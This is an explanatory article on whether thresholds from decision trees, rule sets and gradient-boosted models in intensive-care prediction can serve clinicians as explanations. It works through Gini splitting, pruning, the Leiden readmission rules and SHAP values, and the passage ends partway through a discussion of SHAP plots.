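# Threshold rules from decision-tree and gradient-boosted models in intensive care: can clinicians use them as explanations?

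## Intensive-care prediction, tree models and what a usable explanation must do

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital unit where staff closely monitor critically ill patients and support failing organs, for instance with a ventilator or drugs that maintain blood pressure. Many of its predecessors opened in the late 1950s to help patients breathe during a polio epidemic, according to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016). The monitoring produces a lot of data, which researchers have used since the 1980s to predict what will happen to patients. Many of the newer models consist of decision trees, which split measurements at thresholds, such as a respiratory rate of 24 or more, or a blood urea of 12 or more. Anyone on the ward can read such a threshold, but whether it explains anything useful depends on where the number came from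 and what the clinician wants to know.

### What an ICU records and what models predict

Monitors and nurses supply the vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. The laboratory supplies blood results such as creatinine and urea, which rise when the kidneys fail, and bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails. The patient's record also holds treatments, such as infusions and ventilator use, and the times of these events.

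Hospitals collect these data for patient care, documentation and billing, and those purposes affect what the records contain. Johnson and colleagues mention monitors that record a missing heart rate as 0, and high potassium results marked as spurious in a typed comment because blood cells had burst in the sample. A doctor who reads the comment disregards the result, but an algorithm that receives only the number cannot tell that it is spurious. Missing values are also informative. Bilirubin is the result most often missing from one common ICU score. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* that this is usually because the clinician assumed it was normal and did not order the test.

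Models usually predict death, deterioration, readmission or length of stay. Death may mean death in the ICU, in the hospital or within a fixed number of days. Deterioration means that the patient gets worse in the coming hours, such as by having a cardiac arrest or newly needing a ventilator. Readmission means a return to the ICU after moving to an ordinary ward, so it is relevant to the decision to discharge a patient from the ICU. Length of stay is the total time a patient will spend in the ICU or hospital, and it matters mainly for planning beds.

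Every such prediction also needs a landmark time, a fixed moment when the model makes its estimate, using only earlier data and only patients still present. Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, set theirs 24 hours after ICU admission. They excluded patients who had died or whose ICU stay had ended by then, leaving 51,598 first admissions, and summarized the day's vital signs with measures such as the lowest, highest and last values. A threshold from their model might therefore apply to the highest respiratory rate over the first day rather than the current rate, and clinicians could not use it at admission.

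Studies in this field often use two public databases of American patients. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 73,181 ICU stays, 11.6% of which ended in death in hospital. It contains laboratory results, bedside observations, infusions, procedures and billing codes, with discharge summaries and radiology reports in a separate module. The current release has 94,458 ICU stays, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying the database in ordinary language.

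The eICU Collaborative Research Database is broader, covering more than 200,000 admissions at 208 hospitals. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew it from a remote-monitoring programme run by Philips. It includes vital signs, diagnoses, treatments, care plans and severity scores, but the hospitals do not all record data the same way. Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, could not reconcile the units that different hospitals used for doses of drugs that support blood pressure, so they used only whether a patient had received each drug.

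### Thresholds clinicians already use

ICU clinicians were dividing measurements at thresholds long before algorithms did. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) gives a patient up to 71 points based on 12 routine measurements, age and previous ill health. Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1985) showed in *APACHE II* that the risk of dying in hospital rose with the score across 5,815 ICU admissions at 13 hospitals. According to Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*, a creatinine of 0.6 to 1.4 mg/dL earns no points, 1.5 to 1.9 earns two, 2 to 3.4 earns three, and 3.5 or more earns four.

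SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) came out of a consensus conference in 1994. It grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, and Moreno and colleagues stress that its purpose is to describe how badly the organs are working, whereas APACHE estimates the risk of death. The two scores also use different limits for what counts as normal. A creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL scores 0 under APACHE II and 1 under SOFA. This difference is reasonable because the scores have different purposes, but it is a reason not to treat clinical thresholds as facts of nature.

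A learned rule such as "respiratory rate at least 24 and urea at least 12" looks just like a line from one of these tables, but its cut-points are chosen differently. Experts on a panel choose a cut-point because it marks a state they recognise and can defend to colleagues, and often because it is easy to remember. An algorithm picks the value that best separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not, in one particular set of records. Those records reflect how the hospital treated patients as well as how ill they were, so the cut-point may too. For example, APACHE II's zero-point band for respiratory rate runs from 12 to 24, so a patient breathing 24 times a minute scores no points under APACHE II but is on the high-risk side of the learned rule. The panel can give clinical reasons for where its band ends, while the only reason for the learned cut-point is that 24 split the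 data best.

Developers of severity scores have increasingly combined the two methods over several decades. A panel of experts set the points in the first APACHE, and Johnson and colleagues describe how each later generation relied more on data. The most thorough combination so far is the 2025 revision of SOFA. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) started with cut-points proposed by a panel and found that they broadly matched those that decision trees produced from records of ICU deaths. The revision changed the thresholds for the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes from 400, 300, 200 and 100 to 300, 225, 150 and 75.

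The protocol put content validity (whether an item measures organ dysfunction at all) ahead of predictive validity. White blood cell counts were a candidate for a new immune item, and mortality was higher at both low and high counts. The panel still dropped the item because it did not accept the counts as a measure of immune dysfunction. An algorithm trained only to predict death would have had no basis for excluding them.

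The older scores are still not safe guides to individual patients, so a learned rule gains little beyond familiarity by resembling APACHE II. Knaus and colleagues designed APACHE II for comparing outcomes between ICUs, and *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* found that it often misclassifies patients when doctors apply it to them one at a time. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that the risks predicted by this whole family of scores did not match observed death rates closely enough for use on single patients.

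### Trees, boosted trees and AUROC

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. In an invented example, the first split is "respiratory rate at least 24". Patients below 24 form one group, and 5% of them died. The rest are split again by "urea at least 12" into a group where 12% died and a group where 30% died. A new patient's predicted risk is the death rate of the group they fall into. Each path from the first split to a group is a threshold rule, and the whole model fits on an index card.

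A gradient-boosted model predicts a patient's risk by adding up the contributions of many small trees. XGBoost and LightGBM are common versions. The model starts from one overall risk for everybody. The first tree corrects part of the error in that starting guess, the next corrects part of what remains, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The result is usually more accurate than a single tree, but its rules no longer fit on an index card. One tree may split respiratory rate at 19, another at 24 and another at 31, each making a small adjustment. The model as a whole therefore has no single threshold, and anyone who wants one has to extract it.

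Researchers mostly compare such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Karim and colleagues' XGBoost model reached 0.803, so it ranked about four in five such pairs correctly.

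The AUROC of 0.803 measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. To raise an alarm, someone must also choose a cut-off on the predicted risk, which is different from a cut-off on a measurement, though people call both "thresholds". At the default cut-off of 0.50, the model identified 9.1% of the patients who died. It correctly classified 99% of the survivors, but because only about one patient in ten died, roughly half of its few alarms would still have been false. Lowering the cut-off catches more deaths but adds false alarms, and it doesn't change the AUROC.

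Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues kept SOFA's point-scoring form but used small decision trees to choose new cut-points from eICU data, then fitted new whole-number points to go with them. Their score reached an AUROC of 0.811 for death in the ICU, compared with 0.751 for a version with the traditional cut-points. An unrestricted XGBoost model reached 0.818 on the same patients, so the readable score performed almost as well by this measure.

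The gain over the traditional version deserves less weight. The comparison score was not quite SOFA, because drug doses and urine output were unavailable. The cut-points and the points changed together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better thresholds. The main analysis required complete measurements, which excluded 90% of the admissions; in a larger group of 61,469, the advantage shrank to about 0.037. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues also tuned their score to predict death, which SOFA was not designed to do. Ranzani and colleagues, who gave priority to description and state that better prediction was not their aim, raised the AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.79.

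### What a rule can explain

In the invented rule described earlier, 30% of patients with a respiratory rate of at least 24 and a urea of at least 12 died. A doctor who reads this rule at the bedside may take it as the answer to any of three questions.

Threshold rules are well suited to identifying who is at risk. A rule picks out a group of patients and gives the group's death rate, and the only concern is whether that rate will hold for new patients.

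A threshold rule from a single decision tree fully explains why the model gives a patient a high risk, because the model does nothing except apply that rule. For a boosted model, the rule is a summary produced by a further procedure, and it may leave out most of what moved the prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, add that even a faithful account of a predictive model describes associations the model has learned, not causes.

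The rule does not show what would lower the patient's risk, though it reads as if it does. If the patient has pneumonia, for example, an opioid could bring the respiratory rate down to 18 and move the patient into the 5% group while the pneumonia got worse. Padmanabhan and colleagues provide a chart that matches clinical questions to explanation methods. The closest question in it is how changing a variable affects *predicted* risk, but the doctor wants to know what would lower the patient's actual risk.

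I think most of the trouble with threshold rules starts in the slide from one of these questions to another.

 Readability does nothing to prevent it, so a usable explanation has to pass five tests:

- Clinicians understand it correctly: a nurse who reads "30% died" takes it to mean three in ten similar past patients, and not a 30% chance of death tonight.
- It is true to the model: when the screen gives high urea as the reason for an alarm, the predicted risk really would have been lower with a normal urea.
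- It is stable: a team that learned 24 as the warning figure in January does not find 19 in its place after a routine update in June.
- It does not mislead for the decision at hand: a rule that links a blood-pressure drug with survival does not persuade a doctor that the patient is well enough to stop it.
- It helps with that decision: a doctor with one free bed and two candidates for it chooses better with the rule than without it.

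An analyst with the model and enough data can check whether a rule is faithful and stable. Judging whether it misleads requires someone who knows how the unit treats its patients. Clinicians have to use the rule to test whether they understand it and whether it helps them.

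## How a single tree or rule set turns measurements into thresholds

The computer finds a threshold such as "respiratory rate at least 24" by trying many cut-points on every variable and keeping the best one. Readers need to know how this search works to understand what the number means and why it is 24 rather than 22.

### Searching for a split

In an invented ICU, 100 of 1,000 patients died. To find the first split, the algorithm sorts the patients by respiratory rate and tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring values, such as below 12 against 12 and above, then below 13 against 13 and above. It then does the same for urea, age and every other variable in the record. Some methods save time by trying only a few cut-points per variable. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) allowed ten, spaced so that roughly equal numbers of records fell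 between them.

Each candidate cut needs a score. The usual one is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group died, its impurity is

2 × p × (1 − p)

This is the chance that two patients picked at random from the group had different outcomes. It is 0 when everybody survived or everybody died, and it peaks at 0.5 when half of them died. For the whole ICU, p is 0.1 and the impurity is 0.180. A cut at a respiratory rate of 24 produces these groups:

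| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.180 |
| Respiratory rate below 24 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.095 |
| Respiratory rate at least 24 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.420 |

A split's score is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size: 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.420 = 0.160. This is lower than the impurity of 0.180 before the split, although the fast-breathing group is more mixed than the ICU as a whole. If no other cut on any variable scores lower, the algorithm keeps this one. It would reject a cut at 23 that scored 0.161, even though the difference could be due to a handful of patients.

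Gini impurity can detect an improvement that counting wrong guesses misses, because it responds to changes in risk even when the best guess stays the same. Before the split, the best guess for every patient is survival, which is wrong 100 times. After the split, survival is still the best guess on both sides, because only 30% of the fast-breathing patients died, so the guesses are wrong 40 + 60 = 100 times. By this count, a split that separates a 5% risk from a 30% risk is no improvement. On 109 datasets, Van der Linden and colleagues found that trees grown one split at a time did significantly worse when the score was accuracy than when it was Gini impurity or entropy, a similar measure from information theory. The choice of score matters a lot in intensive care, where survivors outnumber deaths in most groups.

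The algorithm repeats the search inside each group. Among the 200 fast-breathing patients, suppose the best cut is urea at 12. It separates 80 patients, 40 of whom died, from 120 patients, 20 of whom died. This lowers impurity from 0.420 to 0.367 among the 200 and from 0.160 to 0.149 for the tree as a whole.

Only those 200 patients influenced where the urea cut fell. In the other 800, the best cut might be 9 or 20, or urea might not matter at all. So "urea at least 12" is not a general danger line, though someone who sees it quoted without the respiratory rate will probably read it that way.

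Software often adds up the impurity reductions for each variable and reports the total as that variable's "importance". Here the total is 0.020 for respiratory rate and about 0.011 for urea. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, such totals don't show the direction of an effect or the value at which it begins, so a chart of them cannot replace the thresholds.

### Stopping, pruning and reading the rules

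Without limits, the algorithm would keep splitting until almost every group contained only survivors or only patients who died. The tree would fit the data used to build it almost perfectly, but many of its last splits would reflect chance differences between the patients in that sample. Developers prevent this by setting a maximum depth (the number of splits between the top of the tree and a final group) or a minimum number of patients per group.

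They can also grow a large tree and cut it back, which is called pruning. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the standard tree algorithm since 1984, does this by adding a penalty for every final group to the tree's impurity and keeping the version with the lowest total. In the invented ICU, no split gives one group and an impurity of 0.180, the respiratory-rate split gives two groups and 0.160, and adding the urea split gives three groups and 0.149. With a penalty of 0.005 per group, the totals are 0.185, 0.170 and 0.164, so CART keeps the full tree. With a penalty of 0.015, they are 0.195, 0.190 and 0.194, so it removes the urea split. With a penalty of 0.03, it removes both splits.

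Developers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the training patients into, say, five parts, grow trees on four, check the predictions on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking. This is sensible, but whether urea appears in the finished model can then depend on a setting that clinicians never see.

The unpruned tree has three paths from the first split (the root) to a final group (a leaf), and so gives three rules:

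- Respiratory rate below 24: 5% died.
- Respiratory rate at least 24 and urea below 12: 17% died.
- Respiratory rate at least 24 and urea at least 12: 50% died.

Every patient satisfies exactly one of these. The 50% comes from only 80 patients, so even a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 61%. The true figure is also probably somewhat lower than 50%, because the search picked the cut that worked best in these particular patients.

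### What makes rules hard to read

Each extra level of depth can double the number of rules, so a tree of depth 4 has up to 16 rules and a tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024. The *Decision Trees* user guide for scikit-learn, the most common software, states that deeper trees have more complex rules and fit the data more closely.

A decision tree can become unwieldy even on a small dataset. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) report that CART produced an average of 87 rules with eight conditions each on a public diabetes dataset of 768 records. Their own method needed three or four rules with about two conditions each, and it ranked people better, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.667. The comparison probably overstates their method's advantage, because they left competing methods at default settings and scikit-learn's CART does not prune by default. Still,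 an analyst who ran the standard software with those defaults on this dataset would get a tree of about 87 rules.

Long paths also tend to test the same variable repeatedly. A path might run "urea at least 8, respiratory rate at least 24, urea at least 12, age at least 70, urea below 30". The reader has to work out that the first urea test is redundant and that the other two mean urea is at least 12 but below 30. Yang and van Leeuwen add that some conditions on a path don't narrow the group and are there only because all the paths have to fit together in one tree.

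Rules can also come from a rule list, which joins them with "if" and "else if" and gives each patient the prediction of the first rule that fits. Each rule therefore applies only to patients who fit none of the earlier ones. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups with probabilistic rules* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, illustrates this with animals: if it has feathers, it is a bird; else if it has two legs, it is a chimpanzee. Read alone, the second rule would classify a hen as a chimpanzee. In an ICU the mistake would be harder to spot. If a list began with "on a ventilator: 40%" and continued with "else if respiratory rate at least 24: 15%", a nurse who remembered only the second rule could apply it to a ventilated patient and badly underestimate the risk.

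A rule set drops the "else", which seems to make it easier to read but lets a patient satisfy several rules that disagree. Yang and van Leeuwen use flight delays as their example. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay for winter flights in snow, and another gives 35% for evening departures from large hubs. A flight leaving a large hub at 18:30 in a December snowstorm satisfies both. Many methods settle this by ranking the rules, for instance by accuracy, and following the one ranked higher. The hub rule then means "35%, unless a higher-ranked rule also applies", but the printed rule omits that condition. In this respect, such a rule set is worse than a rule list, which shows its order.

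### Alternatives to greedy search

Growing a tree one split at a time is called greedy search because the algorithm takes the best split available at each step and never goes back. It can miss a slightly worse first split that would allow a much better second one. An optimal tree algorithm instead finds the best combination of splits for a tree of a given size. This is computationally hard, which Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, give as the reason greedy methods became so widespread.

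Faster algorithms have made small optimal trees practical. Across 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees classified new cases more accurately than CART trees of the same depth, by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Without a depth limit, CART was as accurate as the optimal trees, but its trees were about five times as large.

Their experiment with artificial data is more relevant to interpreting thresholds. They generated records from a known tree with eight final groups and asked each method to recover it. With enough data, both methods predicted perfectly, but the optimal tree had eight groups and CART's had eleven. A greedy tree like CART's can therefore predict perfectly and still contain splits that have no counterpart in the process that produced the data. When they limited CART to a depth of four, one level more than the true tree has, its accuracy stayed at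 98% no matter how many records they added.

These optimal trees did best when they maximised accuracy directly, but that can be a problem in intensive care. In the invented ICU, the three-rule tree is no more accurate than having no tree at all, since both make 100 mistakes. An accuracy-maximising algorithm with only those splits to choose from would put everybody in one group. Developers of an optimal tree for a rare outcome need to optimise a different measure, such as how well the tree fits the risks.

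Hong and Chen look for a single best rule and let the user decide how to balance its size against its purity. They score a rule by taking the number of cases it covers and subtracting a weight times the number it gets wrong. In the invented ICU, "respiratory rate at least 24" covers 200 patients, 140 of whom survived, while adding the urea condition leaves 80 patients, 40 of whom survived. With a weight of 1, the broad rule scores 60 and the narrow rule 40. With a weight of 1.5, the broad rule scores −10 and the narrow rule 20. The best rule therefore depends on how much the user minds false alarms, and an advantage of this method is that the user has to state this explicitly.

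Sparse scores use thresholds without a tree. They assign whole-number points to bands of each variable, as APACHE II does, but an algorithm chooses the variables, bands and points together. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built such scores from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. In their 15-variable score, age adds no points up to 45, 4 points up to 60, 7 up to 74, 11 up to 80 and 13 above 80. A total of 50 points corresponds to a 12.7% risk of dying in hospital, and 67 points to a 50% risk.

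On eICU patients, this short score reached an AUROC of 0.859, close to the 0.871 of APACHE IV, which needs 142 variables. SAPS II, an older score with 17 variables, reached 0.844.

Crossing a threshold in a score adds the same number of points whatever the patient's other results are, whereas its effect in a tree can depend on those results. The score therefore cannot give extra weight to the combination of fast breathing and high urea. However, its developers can require that the points never fall as a measurement gets worse, as Zhu and colleagues did for bilirubin, urea, blood pressure and level of consciousness. An ordinary tree does not guarantee this, so a clinician may find a branch where a worse result lowers the predicted risk.

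### The Leiden readmission rules

Yang and colleagues applied short rules to the daily ICU decision of whether a patient is ready to move to an ordinary ward. They started with 15,749 admissions to Leiden University Medical Center between January 2011 and January 2020. They excluded, among others, stays under 12 hours, patients who died in the ICU and direct transfers to other hospitals, which left 12,172.

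The outcome was a return to the ICU or the medium care unit within seven days of discharge to a general ward. This happened 852 times, or after 7.0% of admissions (the article gives 6.71%, which does not match its counts). The team had no data on do-not-resuscitate orders, so patients whom doctors had decided not to readmit count as not readmitted, however ill they became.

The landmark time was ICU discharge, so the model could use the whole stay. For each repeated measurement, the team calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and number of readings over the first 24 hours, the last 24 hours and the full stay. Adding patient characteristics and markers for missing data brought the total to 550 variables.

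The model was a truly unordered rule set, a method Yang and van Leeuwen developed. The method starts with no rules and builds them one at a time by adding conditions. It keeps up to ten partial rules as candidates, which makes it less greedy than CART. It accepts a new rule only if the rule shortens the total description of the data, which is the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to record who was readmitted, given those rules. Each condition must therefore save more bits than it adds. By their formula, with 550 variables and 20 cut-points each, a second condition adds about 14 bits to a rule. This added length serves the same purpose as CART's pruning penalty but needs no tuning.

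The result was five rules. Three of them use test results and vital signs:

| Rule | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea of the stay at least 12.1, and median respiratory rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 494 | 22.3% |
| Longest clotting time (APTT) of the stay at least 43.1, and mean urea of the stay at least 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Mean white cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.81 | 464 | 16.2% |
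| None of the five rules | 3,220 | 5.9% |

The remaining two rules rely partly on how often staff measured potassium or platelets. A later section discusses the problems this raises.

The 12.1 threshold applies to the highest urea of the entire stay, so a patient whose urea peaked at 30 and has since fallen to 8 still meets the condition on the day of discharge, and nothing the doctors do can change that. The rule table omits units. Dutch laboratories report urea in mmol/L, where 12.1 is clearly high. American hospitals report blood urea nitrogen in mg/dL, where 12 is normal and the equivalent threshold would be about 34.

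The decimals suggest more precision than the search had. By default, the method tries 20 cut-points per variable, which divide the patients into 21 groups of roughly equal size. The white-cell rule covers 464 of the 9,737 patients in the training data, almost exactly the one in 21 expected above the highest cut-point. So 20.81 was probably the highest value the search could try, and a higher one might have fitted better.

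Yang and colleagues attached a clinical annotation to each rule. For urea and respiratory rate, they suggest kidney trouble with faster breathing to compensate, respiratory failure, or combined kidney and respiratory failure. These are all plausible, but the team wrote the annotations after seeing the rules, and one this broad would be hard to disprove. It therefore adds little evidence that the threshold reflects a real mechanism.

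#### Patients who satisfy several rules

The counts for the five rules and the leftover group add up to 10,627, which is 890 more than the number of training patients. Some patients, at most 890 (9%), must therefore have satisfied more than one rule. For each of them, the model uses the readmission rate among everyone who satisfies at least one of the rules that patient meets. For example, a patient who meets both the urea-and-breathing rule and the clotting rule gets the rate among all patients who meet either. No rule takes priority over another, so each one applies exactly as printed.

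However, the model never uses the return rate among patients who meet both rules, which can produce odd results. Suppose 100 patients meet only rule A and 10 of them return, 100 meet only rule B and 10 return, and 100 meet both and 50 return. The risk for each rule by itself is 30% (60 of 200). For a patient who meets both rules, the model pools all 300 patients, 70 of whom return, and gives a risk of 23%. This is lower than the 30% it gives a patient who meets only one rule, even though half of the patients who meet both return.

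Yang and van Leeuwen reasonably defend pooling on the grounds that few patients usually meet both rules, so the observed rate in that group would be unreliable. They also prove that pooling makes the model fit worse unless the patients who meet only A, only B or both all have the same risk, so the search tends to avoid cases like the one above. In their benchmark, picking one of the applicable rules at random changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

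That is reassuring about the model's overall ranking, but less so about a small group of very ill patients, who barely affect an average over everyone. In Leiden, the urea-and-breathing rule and the clotting rule both require high urea, so some patients probably meet both. A doctor would expect those patients to be at especially high risk, but the article's rule table doesn't include their readmission rate.

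#### Accuracy and what remains untested

Yang and colleagues set aside a random 2,435 patients for testing and compared their rules with other models:

| Model | Rules | Average conditions per rule | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unordered rule set | 5 | 2.0 | 0.705 (0.666–0.746) |
| CART | 27 | 4.2 | 0.686 (0.644–0.724) |
| CN2, an older rule-set method | 846 | 2.5 | 0.647 (0.603–0.688) |
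| Random forest, an average of many trees | – | – | 0.727 (0.685–0.766) |
| XGBoost | – | – | 0.752 (0.716–0.785) |

The five rules did at least about as well as a CART tree with 27 rules and are easier to read. The claim that they predict better than CART is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. With only about 170 readmissions in the test set, wide intervals were unavoidable. The interval for XGBoost also overlaps with that of the rules, though much less. Overlap does not prove that two models are equally good, since the team tested them on the same patients and a direct comparison could still reveal a difference. The article gives an interval for each model but none for the differences. The five rules are probably less accurate than XGBoost, perhaps by around 0.05, but the study is too small to measure the gap precisely.

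For a discharge decision, the risk attached to each rule matters more than the AUROC. The urea-and-breathing rule has the highest risk of the five, yet 384 of its 494 patients did not return within a week. A unit that kept all 494 in the ICU would keep more than three patients who would not have returned in that time for every one who would have. The rule also covers only about 110 of the roughly 680 readmissions in the training data. The risks come from the same patients that the search used to choose the cut-points, so they will probably be less extreme in new patients.

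Each short rule fully explains the model's prediction, so all patients it covers get the same predicted risk, even though they differ in many other ways. To describe those differences, Yang and colleagues fitted a separate regression within each group. The regression for the urea-and-breathing group used 30 variables.

The study tested the rules only on patients from the same hospital and the same years. Another ICU could check them fairly easily by counting its own patients who meet a rule and seeing how many return, an advantage of this kind of model that Yang and colleagues rightly stress. The team did not show the rules to any clinicians outside the project, so it is unknown whether doctors would understand them correctly or make better discharge decisions with them. The team calls a user study a necessary step before anyone deploys the model.

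## How to get readable thresholds out of a gradient-boosted model

In Leiden, XGBoost probably predicted readmission somewhat better than the five short rules, but it produced no rules that doctors could read. A team that wants the accuracy of a boosted model and readable thresholds can try four methods. It can use SHAP values to divide each prediction among the variables, or train an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a boosted model that keeps a separate risk curve for each variable. It can also extract a few rules from the trees, or train one small tree to imitate the large model.

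### How boosting builds a prediction

In the invented ICU, a boosted model first assigns every patient the overall risk of 0.10. It then calculates each patient's error, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk. The error is 0.90 for a patient who died and −0.10 for a survivor. The first tree predicts these errors. If it splits at a respiratory rate of 24, the average error is +0.20 in the faster-breathing group, where 30% died, and −0.05 in the other group, where 5% died.

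The model adds only a fraction, called the learning rate, of each correction. With a rate of 0.1, the risk of the fast-breathing patients rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and everyone else's falls to 0.095. The algorithm then recalculates the errors and fits the next tree to them. If the first ten trees all made the same split, the risk of the fast-breathing group would reach about 0.23 and would approach 0.30 with more trees. Later trees usually use other variables and cut-points, because those now reduce the error more.

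Real software adds up log-odds instead of risks, so the total can never imply a risk below 0% or above 100%. The log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 at a risk of 50% and negative below that. XGBoost sums the outputs of all its trees and predicts the outcome if the sum is positive (Peixoto Chagas et al., 2026, *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*).

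Each tree in a gradient-boosted model is easy to read on its own, but the model is hard to read partly because it contains so many rules. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, calculate that 500 trees with six levels of splits contain 32,000 rules, and each patient satisfies 500 of them, one per tree.

The numbers attached to the rules are also misleading when read alone, because each is a correction to the earlier trees' prediction, not a death rate as in a single decision tree. Tree 300 might contain the rule "respiratory rate at least 24: −0.003" only because the first 299 trees had predicted slightly too high a risk for patients breathing that fast. Someone who read only that tree would conclude that fast breathing is protective.

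### SHAP values

A SHAP value is the share of one prediction's distance from the average prediction that is credited to one variable. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. For variable k out of d variables, the formula is

φ(k) = sum over all sets S of the other variables of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

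Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the variables in S have this patient's values and the others vary. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction from adding variable k to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over all possible orders of adding the variables.

Take the two-split tree from the invented ICU and a patient with a respiratory rate of 26 and a urea of 14. The tree gives this patient a risk of 0.50, which is 0.40 above the average of 0.10. With two variables, the formula needs four averages:

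| Values filled in | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Respiratory rate 26 | 0.30 |
| Urea 14 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.50 |

The 0.14 is a weighted average across all patients. The 80% who breathe slowly have a risk of 0.05 whatever their urea, and the 20% who breathe fast would have a risk of 0.50 if their urea were 14.

If respiratory rate comes first, it adds 0.20 and urea then adds 0.20. If urea comes first, it adds 0.04 and respiratory rate then adds 0.36. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.20 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.28 for respiratory rate and (0.04 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.12 for urea. The two averages add up to the 0.40 being explained.

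The credit of 0.28 for respiratory rate doesn't show that the tree cuts at 24, and a patient breathing 40 times a minute would get the same credit. Nor does a credit measure how much the prediction would change if the value were different. With a urea of 8, this patient's predicted risk would fall by 0.33, from 0.50 to 0.17, although urea received a credit of only 0.12. A patient with a respiratory rate of 18 and a urea of 14 even gets a credit of +0.02 for urea, although the tree never tests urea in slow-breathing patients.

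#### Two versions and correlated variables

These calculations used the path-dependent version of SHAP. When this version treats a variable's value as unknown, it follows both branches of any split on that variable and weights them by the number of training patients who went each way. The interventional version takes a sample of patients, sets their respiratory rates to 26, keeps their own urea values and averages the tree's predictions.

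The two versions agree in this example only if urea is unrelated to respiratory rate. Suppose that 80 of the 800 slow-breathing patients and 80 of the 200 fast-breathing patients have a urea of at least 12. That makes 160 of all 1,000 patients with high urea, and setting everyone's respiratory rate to 26 gives an average prediction of 0.22, not 0.30. The credits become 0.24 for respiratory rate and 0.16 for urea.

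The path-dependent version has a worse problem. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that it can give different credits for two trees that make identical predictions. The invented ICU shows how. Rebuild the tree so that it tests urea first and respiratory rate second, with the same predicted risk for every possible patient:

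| Tree | SHAP version | Respiratory rate | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate first | Path-dependent | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Urea first | Path-dependent | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Either | Interventional | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Under the path-dependent version, changing the order of two splits switches the main reason for this patient's high risk from breathing to kidney function. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, a 2022 paper, traces the problem to path weights that treat the splitting variables as independent of the rest. In the first tree, the method assumes that 20% of high-urea patients breathe fast, but half of them do.

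An analyst may not notice which version the software used. According to Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), however, lists the interventional version as the default in TreeSHAP, the usual program for tree models.

The interventional version is better for describing what a model does, because it depends only on the predictions. However, it can combine values that no real patient could have. For example, the mortality model by Karim and colleagues uses both the highest and the last respiratory rate of the first day. The interventional version could combine one patient's highest rate of 26 with another's last rate of 35, even though the last rate cannot exceed the highest. The credits would then depend partly on predictions for impossible patients.

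#### Why the zero crossing is not a cut-off

To recover thresholds, analysts plot a variable's SHAP value against its measured value for many patients. A sudden jump in the plot reflects splits in the model. In the invented tree, the SHAP values for respiratory rate jump at 24, but they don't form a single line, because a rate of 26 has a SHAP value of 0.28 in a patient with high urea and 0.15 in one with low urea. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues object to SHAP partly because it merges a variable's own effect with its share of interactions like this one.

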